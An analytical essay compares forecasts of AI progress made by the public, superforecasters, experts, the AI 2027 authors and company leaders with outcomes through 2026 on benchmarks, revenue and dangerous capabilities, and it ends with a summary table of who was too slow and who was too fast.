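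In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of that post objected that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Such a small set does make the score imprecise, but a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems only about 5% of the time.

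The panel made a similar error in the spring of 2026, over a much shorter period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for the longest software task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model would complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Median forecasts ranged from three hours for the public to 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Mythos Preview.

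### Benjamin Todd's review

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. He found that company leaders predicted progress a little too fast, but thought a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

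Todd also grades his own forecasts. He had expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027. He offers two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. He argues that doubling a score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as doubling it from 10% to 20%, so a model at 10% is much closer to a high score than it looks.

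He is not a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and a review that finds that other forecasters underestimated progress suits that argument. But his main comparisons use LEAP's questions, which had fixed wording and deadlines. He also reports the forecasts that leaned towards overestimation, such as his own revenue estimate of $225 billion for the end of 2026, which he thinks may prove too high.

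*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier years. In forecasting contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021, forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and they did so again in the contest for 2023. The paper adds that experts in the field expected even less progress than the forecasters did. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected more progress than the forecasters, so it's risky to conclude from either result that one group always expects less.

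### Forecasts that ran ahead

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of what its authors could measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that quantitative progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the same project, gives a range of roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics are included and how they are combined.

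At 65% of the expected pace, something forecast for 12 months ahead takes about 18.5 months. At 75%, it takes 16. A margin of a quarter of the forecast period would allow 15 months, or a pace of 80%, so the scenario was too fast on the first two figures and borderline on the latest range. The project also dropped some old predictions from the August comparison, including its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so faster progress doesn't fully explain the rise from 65%.

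The average also combines errors in both directions. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario, while its annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. By September 2026 the revenue gap had widened. Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at around $65 billion, against $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario. The project calls its forecast of public concern about AI its biggest error. AI seemed more prominent than a year earlier, but the survey the project had chosen as a measure showed no progress.

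Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts were not consistently too fast. According to FutureSearch, in 2025 they pushed back their dates for AI that outperforms the best programmers, then in the first months of 2026 they moved those dates about a year and a half earlier. Anyone who pushed the dates back further at the end of 2025 to correct for their optimism would have repeated a correction the two had already made.

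Company leaders' boldest claims are mostly about general ability. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, a prediction that isn't due until the end of 2027. Musk's claim about 2025 failed. The AI Forecast Ledger also lists two predictions as missed, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

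### Do forecasters underestimate AI in general?

The evidence that forecasters generally underestimate AI progress is strongest in surveys since 2021. People with different training, answering different questions with dates set in advance, repeatedly expected less progress than occurred. Their errors on mathematics were very large, and cannot be explained by someone choosing afterwards which forecasts to score. Forecasters underestimated revenue as well as test results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

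The lean towards underestimation disappears among people who already expected fast progress. The AI Digest respondents underestimated progress on two of five benchmarks, were about right on two and overestimated it on one. *AI 2027* overestimated progress on most of its metrics. This suggests that most people gave too little weight to a fast trend that some others had noticed, not that AI progress was impossible to foresee. If it had been, these groups should have underestimated it too.

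### Do they overestimate practical effects?

Another possibility is that forecasters underestimate how well models do on tests and overestimate their real-world effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had written that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the pessimists do. The biology forecasts fit this pattern well, since experts underestimated models on the virology test and overestimated them in the laboratory trial. The predictions about the 2024 elections and public concern over AI also fit.

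Revenue does not fit this pattern, since it is one of the most practical measures and nearly everyone underestimated it. Epoch AI treats it as a possible counterexample. Usage also exceeded expectations. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Forecasters made no large error in either direction about the economy as a whole, since most expected little effect on output or employment by now.

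A narrower version survives these objections. Forecasters may overestimate AI's effects only when somebody has to want the result and complete a series of steps that a model cannot do alone, as in growing a virus or overturning an election. By contrast, people can pay for a chatbot and use it at work without mastering anything difficult. This version fits the pooled table, but so would almost any rule written after looking at it. The forecast that 7% of novices would complete the Active Site trial with 2026 models is a better test. If a repeat of the trial finds 20%, people will have underestimated AI in the laboratory as well.

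### Does the lean vanish once selection is allowed for?

A sceptic would say that the forecasts have no lasting bias, and that forecasters tend to place milestones the same number of years away whatever the evidence. Alexander describes a joke known as Platt's Law, that forecasts of human-level AI are always about 30 years away. Over six years, the median date that researchers in the two surveys predicted for a milestone moved three years later, about half the shift that Platt's Law implies.

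Forecasts of when AI would solve famous mathematics problems, for example, moved later even though AI was improving quickly. Researchers surveyed in 2023 put a solution 27 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The survey of December 2024 put it about 30 years away.

Someone with this habit will overestimate progress when it is slow and underestimate it when it is fast. This fits the longer history. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the field's most visible early predictions underestimated how hard perception and common sense would be, and the 2016 survey was balanced. On this view, the errors since 2021 arose because progress was fast in those years, and a forecaster who now adds a correction for underestimation will overshoot as soon as progress slows.

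Selection clearly affects the pooled table, where dropping two headlines removes the difference between the columns. It affects the tournament and LEAP results much less, because nobody picked those questions after the outcomes were known. The sceptical view is therefore convincing about forecasters' long-run tendencies, but not in its claim that recent surveys had no lean. The evidence on dangerous capabilities, perhaps half a dozen independent surprises, best fits the narrower claim about tests and difficult practical steps.

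### Who was too slow and who was too fast

| Forecasters | General AI progress | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Far too slow | Too few scored forecasts |
| Superforecasters | Far too slow on the 2022 questions, still too slow in 2026 | Too slow on the virology test, too fast on the laboratory trial |
| Experts | Too slow, usually by less | The same, with virologists furthest out on the laboratory trial |
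| AI Digest respondents | About right on benchmarks, too slow on revenue | Too slow on hacking and on OpenAI's CBRN rating |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | Somewhat too fast, except on revenue | On time about hacking in 2025 |
| Company leaders and staff | Somewhat too fast | Mostly on time, often about their own decisions |
| Governments | Few scored forecasts | Mostly on time, too slow about automated hacking |

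The ranking of experts above superforecasters is the least certain part. Experts assigned higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI progress that came after 2022, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all the tournament's resolved questions. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did on at least one question. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters had also raised their estimate of the impact AI will have by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

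Company leaders rank well partly because the errors are measured in years, not as a share of the time forecast. If they expect an event in six months and it takes 18, they are off by one year, while the LEAP experts were off by more than four years on FrontierMath. But the event took three times as long as they forecast. Most of their successful forecasts of dangerous capabilities were also about thresholds that their own companies would declare. On hacking, where outsiders could check, competitors needed less time than Logan Graham of Anthropic expected.
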